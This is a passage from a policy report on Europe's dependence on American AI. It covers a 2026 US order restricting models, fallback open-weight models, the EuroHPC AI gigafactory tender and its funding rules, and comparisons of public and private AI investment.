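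A second, closer precedent is the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American AI chips, most other countries faced caps, and countries under arms embargoes got almost none. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, if training them had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Much of western Europe was in the first tier and much of eastern Europe in the second, so the rule divided the EU's single market. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

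Under the diffusion rule, a government could at least read the criteria and see which tier it was in, but it could do neither in June 2026. The rule is still better evidence than the June order that Washington might deliberately treat some EU countries worse than others, because Washington did so openly in the rule, after long preparation and with no emergency. Rescinding the rule left the underlying law in place, and Lutnick relied on that law in his letter to Anthropic.

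### Contracts and second suppliers

The cheapest protection is a promise from the supplier. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. Such a promise has some value against a threat that builds over months, but it would have helped little on 12 June, because a lawsuit takes far longer than 90 minutes and a contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law. Most customers who lost Fable 5 had no contractual remedy.

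A second supplier is more useful. A European company that already had an account with OpenAI could have moved its work to GPT-5.5 that evening. A second supplier protects against an order aimed at one developer but not one aimed at a country, since the same government can send orders to OpenAI and Google too. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. They also advise organisations to practise the switch regularly, which takes staff time but would show how much of their software works with only one model.

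### Open-weight models on domestic machines

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that any country besides the United States and China can train frontier models independently. They estimate instead what a country with little AI of its own could realistically buy:

| What the country gets | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Machines under its own control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government withdrawing a model |
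| Control over its data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and priorities | Less than $10 million per model | Developers neglecting local needs |
| People and institutions that can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the models available |

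These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for one country, and the whole EU would need more. They are still small compared with the $1–3 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski cite as a projected cost of training a single frontier model in late 2027. The last row overlaps with safety research.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 each, so 64 would cost roughly $2–3 million, plus electricity and staff. A large ministry can afford that, but serving a whole country's civil servants would take many such installations.

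The fallback would be less capable than the best closed models, at least at exploiting software flaws. In their assessment of 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes that ran Kimi K3 through a simulated company network also tested it on ExploitBench. In this test, a model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

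The score comes from a single benchmark, so it is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of twenty to zero. A European office could probably manage with Kimi K3 for drafting, translation, summaries and most programming, but a team searching its own software for dangerous flaws would be much worse off without the American models. Washington restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their ability to find such flaws, so Europe is most likely to lose access to American models for the work where Kimi K3 is the weakest substitute.

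Governments can also restrict the supply of open-weight models. Beijing, for example, could stop Chinese companies from releasing future models. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that open-weight models are attractive partly because no country can suddenly ban their use, but this is true only of weights already downloaded. In July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral issued a joint statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site or a hosted service.

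### What Europe could withhold

Europe could also try to deter a cut-off by threatening to withhold ASML's EUV machines. Shamir argues that the United States cannot indefinitely restrict access to its models while it depends on allies for components, and he wants the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and others to act together.

The threat is poorly targeted as well as slow to take effect. A halt in deliveries would first hurt ASML's customers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had nothing to do with the June order. ASML would lose revenue immediately, and the eventual chip shortage would hurt European buyers as well as American AI companies. A government might accept this damage in a long and serious conflict, but would hardly do so to get one model back after eighteen days.

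Shamir also suggests that Europe build data centres quickly and make American developers depend on them. Developers are short of computing capacity, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent some. But Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic as a company, wherever its servers were. European data centres would give Anthropic a reason to argue Europe's case in Washington, but it already had strong reasons to argue in June and still had to switch the models off.

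Europe's remaining option is to negotiate. When the order came, the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure the supply of AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Membership would not have exempted Europeans, since the order applied to every foreign national. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, and exemptions for allies, and the EU could use its accession to ask for these. Washington might ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for chips. If Europe did the same, it would have more reliable access to American AI but less freedom to use the Chinese models it might need as a fallback.

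## European computing capacity: AI factories and gigafactories

Running an open-weight fallback takes computing capacity, and training a European frontier model would take far more. The EU is adding capacity through AI factories, which use publicly owned supercomputers and already serve users. It also plans much larger gigafactories. EuroHPC opened a call for tenders for these on 30 July 2026 but has not yet chosen anyone to build them.

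### What runs today

EuroHPC oversees 19 AI factories, some of which it is still setting up, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Another 13 sites, called antennas, offer local advice and remote access to an AI factory. EuroHPC says it has deployed 12 supercomputers, but that total includes Alice Recoque, which is not due until 2027.

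The most powerful machine is JUPITER, which EuroHPC puts at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2026. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold in the Biden administration's diffusion rule, would take roughly 70 million hours on one H100, or about four months on all of JUPITER. (This assumes a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second per chip, with training achieving 40% of that.) American developers have already trained models with well over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and JUPITER cannot spend four months on one model because climate scientists, physicists and many others use it too.

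Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for computing time through EuroHPC's access calls. Successful applicants receive hours on a machine, not money. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of each machine, and the countries that helped pay for it allocate the rest. Small companies and startups also get free support from the AI factories.

Grants of computing time can be smaller than they sound. A grant of 50,000 accelerator-hours equals about 69 accelerators running for a month. A startup could use that to adapt an open-weight model to its own field, but not to train a large model from scratch.

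### The gigafactory tender

Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies would build and run the gigafactories, which the EU does not intend to own. EuroHPC and national governments would buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) gives an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion per gigafactory and describes the public sector as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases should make it easier to raise private money.

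Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

Consortia bid in one of two lots, for medium or large sites, and build in two phases. EuroHPC measures the minimum sizes in H100-equivalents but expects bidders to install the newest chips, so the number of physical chips would be smaller than the H100-equivalent figure.

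| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | Up to 4 | Up to 3 | Up to 7 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
| EU money for phase 1 (firm) | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| Further EU money for phase 2 (conditional) | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each | Up to €4 billion |
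| Minimum power for computing in phase 2 | 120 megawatts each | 150 megawatts each | 930 megawatts |

A consortium may spread its gigafactory across several sites or countries, as long as one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. It may also build more than the minimum, but the EU will not pay more than the maximum for its lot.

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which is why reports of the launch gave different sums. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported €10 billion of funding, while Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) counted about €1 billion as committed. The €10 billion is up to €5 billion from the EU and the same amount from member states. Only €1 billion of the EU money is firm, and the governments' matching share brings the firm total to at least €2 billion. The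 Commission hopes to mobilise another €20 billion or more from private investors, which would bring the total to the €30 billion in many headlines. EuroHPC has not yet bought any computing time.

The €4 billion for phase 2 depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt. EuroHPC also needs a successor. Without the phase 2 money, Europe would have seven sites with a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents, and only the Lot 2 sites would be clearly larger than JUPITER.

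### The 17% cap

The EU's contribution also may not exceed 17% of the consortium's spending on computing equipment. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU explained that computing equipment covers processors, memory, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and power systems, and software, but not the building or general utilities. The consortium pays for those and for running the site.

This cap makes the full €5 billion unlikely. Suppose a Lot 2 consortium buys the minimum of 100,000 accelerators at €30,000 each. The equipment would cost €3 billion, and the EU could pay at most 17% of that, or €510 million, about half the €1 billion maximum. Even at €50,000 per accelerator, the EU could pay only €850 million. The consortium would have to spend almost €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

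Phase 1 is closer to the cap. A 40,000-accelerator site gets the full €200 million of EU money if its equipment costs at least €1.18 billion, or about €29,400 per H100-equivalent. A consortium that finds cheaper chips would have to build a bigger site or accept less of it.

### When the public pays

After signing a contract, a consortium has up to 18 months to install the phase 1 machines and pass a technical audit. The EU pays nothing until the site passes the audit. EuroHPC and the governments then buy computing time at an agreed price, in instalments over five years. Once money for phase 2 is available, the consortium has up to 12 months to expand.

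EuroHPC originally planned to let bidders choose between these instalments and an upfront contribution to the equipment. Instalments protect taxpayers if a site opens late or never opens. But the consortium has to raise the whole construction cost itself, using the promise of public purchases to persuade lenders.

A price fixed for five years also shifts some risk to the public. Computing usually gets cheaper as better chips appear, so by 2032 governments could be paying well above the market rate for old machines. For phase 2, EuroHPC requires the price per unit of computing performance to be no higher than in the original bid, but this doesn't guarantee that the price will fall with the market.

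### How much computing the public gets

If an accelerator-hour costs €2, the EU's €200 million for a Lot 2 site would buy 100 million hours. That is equivalent to running about 2,280 accelerators continuously for five years, or less than 6% of a 40,000-accelerator site. The government's matching money would double this to about 4,570 accelerators, or 11%.

The EU's share of the computing time is well below 17% because the hourly price must cover electricity, staff, the building, interest, profit and hours that no one rents, as well as equipment.

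The EU's hours would be of little use for training a large model if they were spread evenly over five years. The EU would have 2,280 accelerators at a time, and a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would take about three and a half years. If the EU could use the whole site at once, the same run would take ten weeks and use about 70% of its hours. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large general-purpose model, the tender requires the consortium to provide the machines in one block only "on a best-efforts basis". The consortium also has commercial customers to serve, who may not agree to stop work for ten weeks.

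Public buyers would also get less computing than this example suggests, because they would not be buying bare machines. EuroHPC divides the services into three layers:

- Layer 1 is access to the accelerators and storage, with software for scheduling jobs. It suits experts who bring their own tools.
- Layer 2 adds ready-made environments for developing, training and running models, so that scientists and developers do not have to manage the machines.
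- Layer 3 offers finished AI services, such as hosted models and translation tools, to public administrations and small companies.

In Lot 1, the public's initial time must be split equally between layer 2 and layer 3. In Lot 2, 60% must go to layer 2 and 40% to layer 3. Public buyers can use part of their layer 2 time as plain layer 1 access, but they pay the layer 2 price for it.

Managed services cost more per hour because the price includes software and support. If layer 2 cost €2.50 an hour and layer 3 cost €4, the average in Lot 2 would be €3.10. The EU's €200 million would then buy the equivalent of about 1,470 accelerators, less than 4% of the site. These prices are assumptions, and bidders have not yet made offers. The managed version is probably worth the extra money for a town hall that wants a translation service, but a research group that knows how to run its own software would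 get more from cheaper, bare machines.

### Who would control the sites

EuroHPC's sovereignty conditions mainly concern operational control and legal immunity. Every consortium needs a coordinator controlled by EU entities or citizens, and a host company established in a member state. These two must run the core systems inside the EU with their own qualified staff. Data about the site's operation must stay in the EU, under a member state's jurisdiction.

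American companies may join a consortium but not lead one. Participation is open to companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Within four years of opening, each site should also have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software, preferably open source. For chips, EuroHPC only encourages bidders to include European designs that they judge good enough.

The largest exception is for big commercial customers. A cloud company such as Microsoft could rent part of a gigafactory and sell services from it on its own terms. The conditions on sovereignty and data residency would not apply to those services, and they don't limit how much of the gigafactory such customers can rent. The operator must still screen users across the whole site, and a public governance body must approve foreign access deals that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy.

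The European AI Forum had urged EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it chose the winners, in a letter of 2 March 2026 titled *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*. The forum represents more than 3,000 AI companies and supports the gigafactories as a way to avoid relying solely on foreign providers. Under the exemption, the forum's members could end up renting computing capacity from a foreign provider inside a gigafactory.

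It still has an advantage over an ordinary American data centre in Europe. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop serving Europeans, Microsoft's services would stop, but the European-controlled operator would keep the machines and could rent them to someone else. A ministry using one of those services would still face the same immediate result as in June. The ministry would benefit from the European operator only if it had a replacement ready to run on the freed machines.

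### Who is bidding

Both lots are still open, so there is no list of bidders yet. EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had been postponed to 3 December after no bids had arrived. Companies often submit complicated bids at the last moment, so the absence of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest.

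On 5 November EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) stressed that the change did not apply to Lot 2. But at the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that Lot 2 bidders would have until 30 December.

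Lot 2 could be the more competitive lot. It has only three places for the largest sites. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain back plans for sites of that size, according to Haeck (2026) in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Some of these countries could still share a place through a cross-border bid.

The Spanish candidate is the best documented. Its consortium includes the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, and it plans to build at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. Portugal's national development bank is in charge of the country's bid, which centres on the port of Sines. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts the public money for computing time there at up to €200 million, which EuroHPC would match.

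There is also a Nordic-Baltic consortium of Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud providers Verda and Nscale, and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nscale is British, so it could take part, but not as coordinator.

The Czech infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data centre it is building near Prague. Sedlák reports in *Sliby vs. realita* that Jan Kavalírek, who works on the company's bid, complained that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise have signed agreements with České Radiokomunikace and together want tens of megawatts of capacity.

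### Where the chips would come from

The accelerators would almost certainly be American. El Derecho reported that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware, and that it presents the letters as part of a recent trade deal with the United States. Such letters generally do not oblige suppliers to deliver, but they may help a consortium that would otherwise be a small customer competing with Microsoft or Google for the same chips.

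The number of chips alone should not be an obstacle. All seven gigafactories at full size would need 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of what the world already had in May 2026. Price is a bigger concern. EuroHPC favours bids with the latest technology, and in November Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels' demand for more powerful chips was pushing consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products and making Spain's task harder.

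Critics object that a programme meant to reduce dependence would send much of its money to American chip companies. The Commission's answer is to start with the best available hardware and bring in European chips and software gradually. This is plausible for software, because good open-source tools already exist and EuroHPC has set a date. It is much less plausible for chips, because a consortium that installed immature European accelerators would risk losing points for performance and would find it harder to attract customers who have written their software for Nvidia's chips.

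Europe could gain more from building the servers and software around the chips. In the Czech project, the French computer maker Bull would have Nvidia servers built at a Foxconn plant in Pardubice, while its Czech engineers develop an open-source software layer to run on them. This would leave Europe dependent on Nvidia for replacement chips but better able to maintain and modify everything else.

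### Electricity, grid connections and permits

EuroHPC requires a site to have enough power for its phase 1 machines on the day it opens, which it estimates at 15–30 megawatts in Lot 1 and 20–50 in Lot 2. The phase 2 minimums are several times higher and would leave room for more accelerators than the required number. At the phase 1 rates of power use per accelerator, 150 megawatts could run between 120,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the required minimum of 100,000.

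Draghi's report found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A site that uses 150 megawatts around the clock consumes about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, so each extra €10 per megawatt-hour adds €13 million to its annual bill. If power cost €50–100 more per megawatt-hour than in the United States, that would add €65–130 million a year.

That is a serious disadvantage, but the machines cost much more. Equipment worth €3 billion loses €600 million of its value a year if the owner writes it off over five years. If the grid connection came six months after the chips were ready, the consortium would lose about €300 million, more than it would pay in two years for even the higher electricity premium. A site with a quick grid connection may therefore be a better choice than one with cheap power.

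A site also needs permits. The Catalan government has approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land at Móra la Nova (Segre, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA*, 2026). It has also given the site final planning approval, despite local opposition over its environmental impact (Castaño, *Llum verda urbanística a la polèmica gigafactoria d'intel·ligència artificial*, 2026).

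The opponents include environmental groups and a trade union, which have formed a campaign to stop the project because of its water and energy use. Alexandre (2026), in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*, estimated that it would use as much electricity as 180,000 homes. If a home uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, that is an average of about 70 megawatts. The estimate dates from April, before EuroHPC set the 150-megawatt minimum for large sites, so the final figure could be about twice as high.

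The Commission also wants the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to help meet its goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity. Tripling the 2025 capacity of 12.4 gigawatts would mean adding about 25 gigawatts. The gigafactories' 930 megawatts would provide less than 4% of that. Ordinary commercial data centres would have to supply nearly all the rest, and the speed of permits and grid connections matters more to them than EuroHPC's money.

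### Doubts about demand and timing

In phase 1, the public sector would buy perhaps a tenth of the computing time at a large site, so each consortium has to find customers for the rest. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand and reliance on the gigafactories for technological sovereignty as a risk. In September 2025, von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". However, a company can express interest with little commitment, while bidding means finding investors for a project worth several billion euros.

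The Commission can point to Europe's shortage of data centres. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. But the gigafactories may still lack paying customers, because a European company that needs a few hundred accelerators may keep renting them from Amazon, which offers more services.

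Big American cloud companies and AI developers are the most reliable customers for tens of thousands of accelerators. EuroHPC accepts this for the early years, but expects consortia to have a plan for attracting more European users over time. The exemption from the sovereignty conditions makes it easier to fill a gigafactory, but any capacity that American companies rent is unavailable to Europeans who want to be independent of them. Public buyers could reduce this problem by committing to buy more computing hours, at greater cost to taxpayers.

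The other common criticism is that the gigafactories will arrive too late. EuroHPC had hoped to open the call in February 2026 but opened it five months later. The Commission now expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year. If a consortium signs its contract in spring 2027 and takes the full 18 months allowed, its gigafactory would open in autumn 2028. The cost of frontier AI is rising so fast that a site that looks large today could look modest by then.

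EuroHPC's answer is to build in phases, so that a smaller site can open before the full gigafactory is ready. It also lets specialised cloud companies take part, since they already know how to install and run large clusters. Phase 1 sites could still be used in 2028 to adapt models, run them for European customers and do research, even if they were too small to train that year's leading models. Private projects don't have to wait for EuroHPC. The startup Sesterce had a building permit for an AI data centre in Alixan, in south-eastern France, before the call opened, as a photograph with Haeck's article shows.

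### Computing time for safety research

EuroHPC reserves no computing time for safety research in its description of the services and their intended users. Layer 3 includes "guardrails" (filters and other controls that limit what a model does) and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. These can help a public body use a model more safely, but buying them does not fund research into why models behave dangerously.

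Safety researchers can apply for time on the AI factories, but they compete with all other applicants. The gigafactories could offer them more, because the EU and each government would decide how to use the hours they buy. At €2 per accelerator-hour, the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed would buy the use of about 11,400 accelerators for five years. Reserving 5% for safety research would provide about 570, enough to run eight copies of Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators each, the minimum its developer recommends. The EU could do this without changing the tender or spending more on computing, although other public users would get less time.

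## How European investment compares with other countries

The headline figure for the EU's gigafactory programme is €30 billion, but only €1 billion of EU money is firmly committed. Gaps like this make international comparisons unreliable, because they can set one government's hoped-for investment against another's actual spending. American companies invest far more in AI than European ones, but the difference between governments is much smaller than it appears from the best-known figures.

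### From a target to money spent

The table sorts investment figures by how close the money is to being spent.

| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A government has named a sum that it would like others to invest | €200 billion for EU data centres by 2036 |
| Announcement | A government or investor has promised money but can still back out | €150 billion from private investors under InvestAI |
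| Mobilised investment | Officials have estimated how much private money a public programme will attract | €20 billion or more for the gigafactories |
| Appropriated budget | Lawmakers have approved the money | Horizon Europe, 2021–2027 |
| Signed contract | A buyer has a binding agreement with a supplier | $454 million of British public AI contracts in 2024 |
| Money spent | The supplier has been paid | €361.4 million invested by OVHcloud in its 2025 financial year |

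Most of the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced for InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 was not firm funding. Private investors had pledged €150 billion, and the EU was to mobilise the other €50 billion, including about €20 billion for gigafactories. The EU has firmly committed €1 billion to the gigafactories, which is 0.5% of the €200 billion total.

Open Future asks in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026) whether the €150 billion pledged by private investors is extra money. Venture capitalists put around $17.5 billion into European AI companies in 2025, up from just over $10 billion the year before. If investors spread their pledge over five years, they would need to invest €30 billion a year, or about $33 billion at $1.10 to the euro. One more year of growth at the 2025 rate would bring venture capital to about $31 billion, so investors could almost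 meet their pledge without changing their plans.

The investors also attached conditions, asking the EU to simplify its laws and create a "competition-driven AI framework". Open Future cites the researcher Leevi Saari, who calls this an "inversion of conditionality". Governments normally attach conditions to their money, but here private investors did. Investors can reply that complicated rules put them off. Still, a plan meant to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology could make its lawmakers more dependent on investors' approval.

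Open Future also accuses the EU of repackaging money it has already committed. In April 2026 the Commission celebrated €1 billion in funding calls for its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. Most of the money comes from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme. But in December 2018 the Commission had already said it wanted the EU to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI, mainly through the same two programmes.

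The charge is fair if people think the €1 billion is new money. The Commission cannot raise its budget halfway through a seven-year period, so it responds to new concerns by moving existing funds. Moving funds can still change what Europe gets. Open Future thinks the latest move shifts support from studying AI towards selling and using it, which could leave less for research.

### What the best-known figures count

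Many comparisons start from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, and public AI investment from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion in the United States and $3.7 billion in Europe, including Britain. On these figures, the US government appears to have spent more than five times as much as all of Europe's governments combined.

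However, the American and European totals for public spending cover different things. Grants make up $15.9 billion of the American total, and contracts make up $3.9 billion. Another $650 million went through "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of deal. The European total covers only contracts, because comparable data on grants are not available for European countries. On contracts alone, the United States spent $3.9 billion and Europe spent $3.7 billion.

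This second comparison slightly overstates European spending. Stanford HAI counted money that American agencies had legally committed, but for many European contracts it had only the maximum value of a multi-year agreement, which the buyer may never reach. But the European figures also leave out grants, which are most of what Horizon Europe does. Grants made up 78% of the American total. If they made up the same share in Europe, the European total would be about $17 billion. The real share is unknown, but the missing grants could explain much of the apparent gap in government spending.

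The table keeps private and public money apart. Percentages are shares of GDP, based on rounded figures for each economy.

| | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | Public AI contracts, 2024 | Public AI grants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion (0.95%) | $0.69 billion (0.002%) | $5.05 billion (0.02%) |
| Europe, including the UK | About $17.5 billion, venture capital only (0.07%) | $1.25 billion (0.005%) | Not counted |
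| UK alone | Part of the European figure | $0.45 billion (0.013%) | Not counted |
| China | $12.4 billion (0.06%) | Not counted | Not counted |

The private investment figures for the United States and China come from the AI Index, while the European figure comes from Open Future and may use a somewhat different definition. The American lead of about sixteen to one is so large that any such difference hardly affects the conclusion.

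China seems to invest no more than Europe relative to the size of its economy, yet Chinese companies lead the world in open-weight models. Private investment figures probably understate Chinese spending because they leave out state-backed funds and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own funds. Europe has state programmes too, but no technology company of Alibaba's size.

The OECD's estimate of EU investment in AI is much larger, at about €257 billion in 2023, according to Open Future. About €33 billion of that was for research and development, and the other €224 billion, including €64 billion of public money, was for putting AI to use. Comparing the OECD's total with Stanford HAI's figure for the United States could misleadingly suggest that Europe had nearly caught up, because the two figures measure different activities, even if both are accurate.

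### Data centres and computing capacity

The table leaves out what the big American cloud companies spend on their own data centres. When they reported results in early 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. These forecasts total about $500 billion, more than a thousand times what OVHcloud invested in its 2025 financial year. Some of the money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some is spent in Europe.

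Adding this sum to the $285.9 billion of private investment could count the same money more than once. An investor may give money to Anthropic, which pays xAI for computing capacity, and xAI may use the payment to buy chips. Anthropic's rent, at $1.25 billion a month, is more than the EU has firmly committed to all seven gigafactories.

Computing capacity is harder to exaggerate than a budget, but the figures for it are less reliable than they seem. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of about 90% for the United States and China comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* bases the figure on data that Epoch AI published in June 2025. So these are not independent estimates, and the data are a year and a half old.

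Those data also classify machines by location. Epoch AI's newer figure of 71% for five American companies measures ownership, which is the better measure for a European government worried about being cut off.

The EU had 20% of the world's commercial data-centre capacity in 2025, but it can have at most 10% of the computing power for frontier AI if the United States and China have 90%. European data centres probably do less AI work than those elsewhere and more ordinary work, such as storing files and running websites. Tripling the EU's data-centre capacity would therefore not triple its AI computing unless the new sites were full of accelerators.

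Europe compares best with other regions on the number of AI supercomputers that governments own or help to pay for. Stanford HAI counts 44 in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. China has 85, North America 41, the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27, and the Middle East and North Africa 3. These figures don't account for the size of each supercomputer, and they exclude the private clusters that hold most of the world's AI computing power.

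### Who spends most on sovereign AI

CNAS also tracks government programmes in its Sovereign AI Index. The index includes projects with government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. The August 2026 update, which covers projects up to June, lists 184 in 67 countries. Infrastructure projects make up 59%, model projects 32% and data projects 9%, with some projects in more than one category.

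Governments launched 41 sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Sixteen were in the Asia-Pacific region and 13 in Europe. India has the most projects of any country, with 11, while 40% of the countries in the index have only one.

Disclosed investment is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. The Middle East and East Asia together account for more than 80%, which leaves less than a fifth for Europe and the rest of the world. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Spain's planned AI factory for health research in Galicia, for example, has a budget of $97.1 million.

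CNAS warns that its totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, so they need to be interpreted with caution. For example, one of the largest entries is a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud. The cloud is a service from the American company Oracle with more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. The budget is about 0.6% of the Emirates' GDP, and the same share of the EU's GDP would be around $135 billion. But 4,000 accelerators at $50,000 each would cost only $200 million, so most of the budget must be for something else, such as software, services or later expansion.

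American suppliers take part in about half of the infrastructure and model projects. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the graphics processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the open-weight model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama.

This dependence may be decreasing. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in August, and about half of the projects added since January have none. But some governments may have become less willing to name their suppliers, and a project without a foreign partner can still run on American chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

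### Why Europe invests less

Profits probably explain most of the gap in data-centre spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can finance data centres from their very profitable existing businesses, and they know they will use much of the capacity themselves. A European cloud company has to persuade lenders before it has customers. This is also why the gigafactory programme relies so heavily on promises of public purchases.

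Capital markets are more important for young AI developers, which may lose money for years and need investors who will buy shares and accept the risk of losing everything. European households keep more of their savings in banks, and banks prefer to lend to firms with steady income and assets to pledge as security. European venture capital jumped in 2025, which suggests that investors will invest when they see promising companies, but it rose from a low level.

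Demand is also more fragmented in Europe. According to Stanford HAI, the US Department of Defense awarded 74% of American spending on AI contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024, or about $600 million. Britain, the largest European buyer, awarded about 36% of the European total, and many governments with their own languages and priorities awarded the rest. The CIA's $600 million contract with Amazon in 2013 shows how much one large customer can help a young industry.

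Expensive electricity also hurts European data centres, but it cannot explain a gap this large, because the extra cost is small compared with the cost of the machines.

Public money alone could not close the gap. In July 2025 the technology lobby group DigitalEurope said that Europe needed another €157–227 billion of investment a year to catch up with other regions (Euronews, 2025). DigitalEurope represents companies that would receive some of this money, and its estimate covers more than AI. But even the lower figure is more than 60% of annual spending under the latest proposal for the whole EU budget.

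### Would matching the United States be a mistake?

The EU would need to invest about $200 billion a year to match American private AI investment as a share of GDP, but there are good reasons not to try.

A lead bought with this much money may not last. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that most frontier developers have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate. They also cite the claim, from an internal Google memo leaked in 2023, that AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop a competitor from catching up. If this is right, Europe could pay for a frontier model and a cheaper open-weight model could match it soon afterwards.

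Less ambitious models are also cheap to train. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, led a government-backed project to train a model called A.X K1 from scratch. According to the CNAS index, the model has 519 billion parameters and its training used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. That is no more than 2.7 million accelerator-hours, which would cost around €5 million at €2 an hour. This excludes the cost of staff, data and failed experiments, and the model is well behind the frontier. Still, a country could fund many such projects for the price of one gigafactory.

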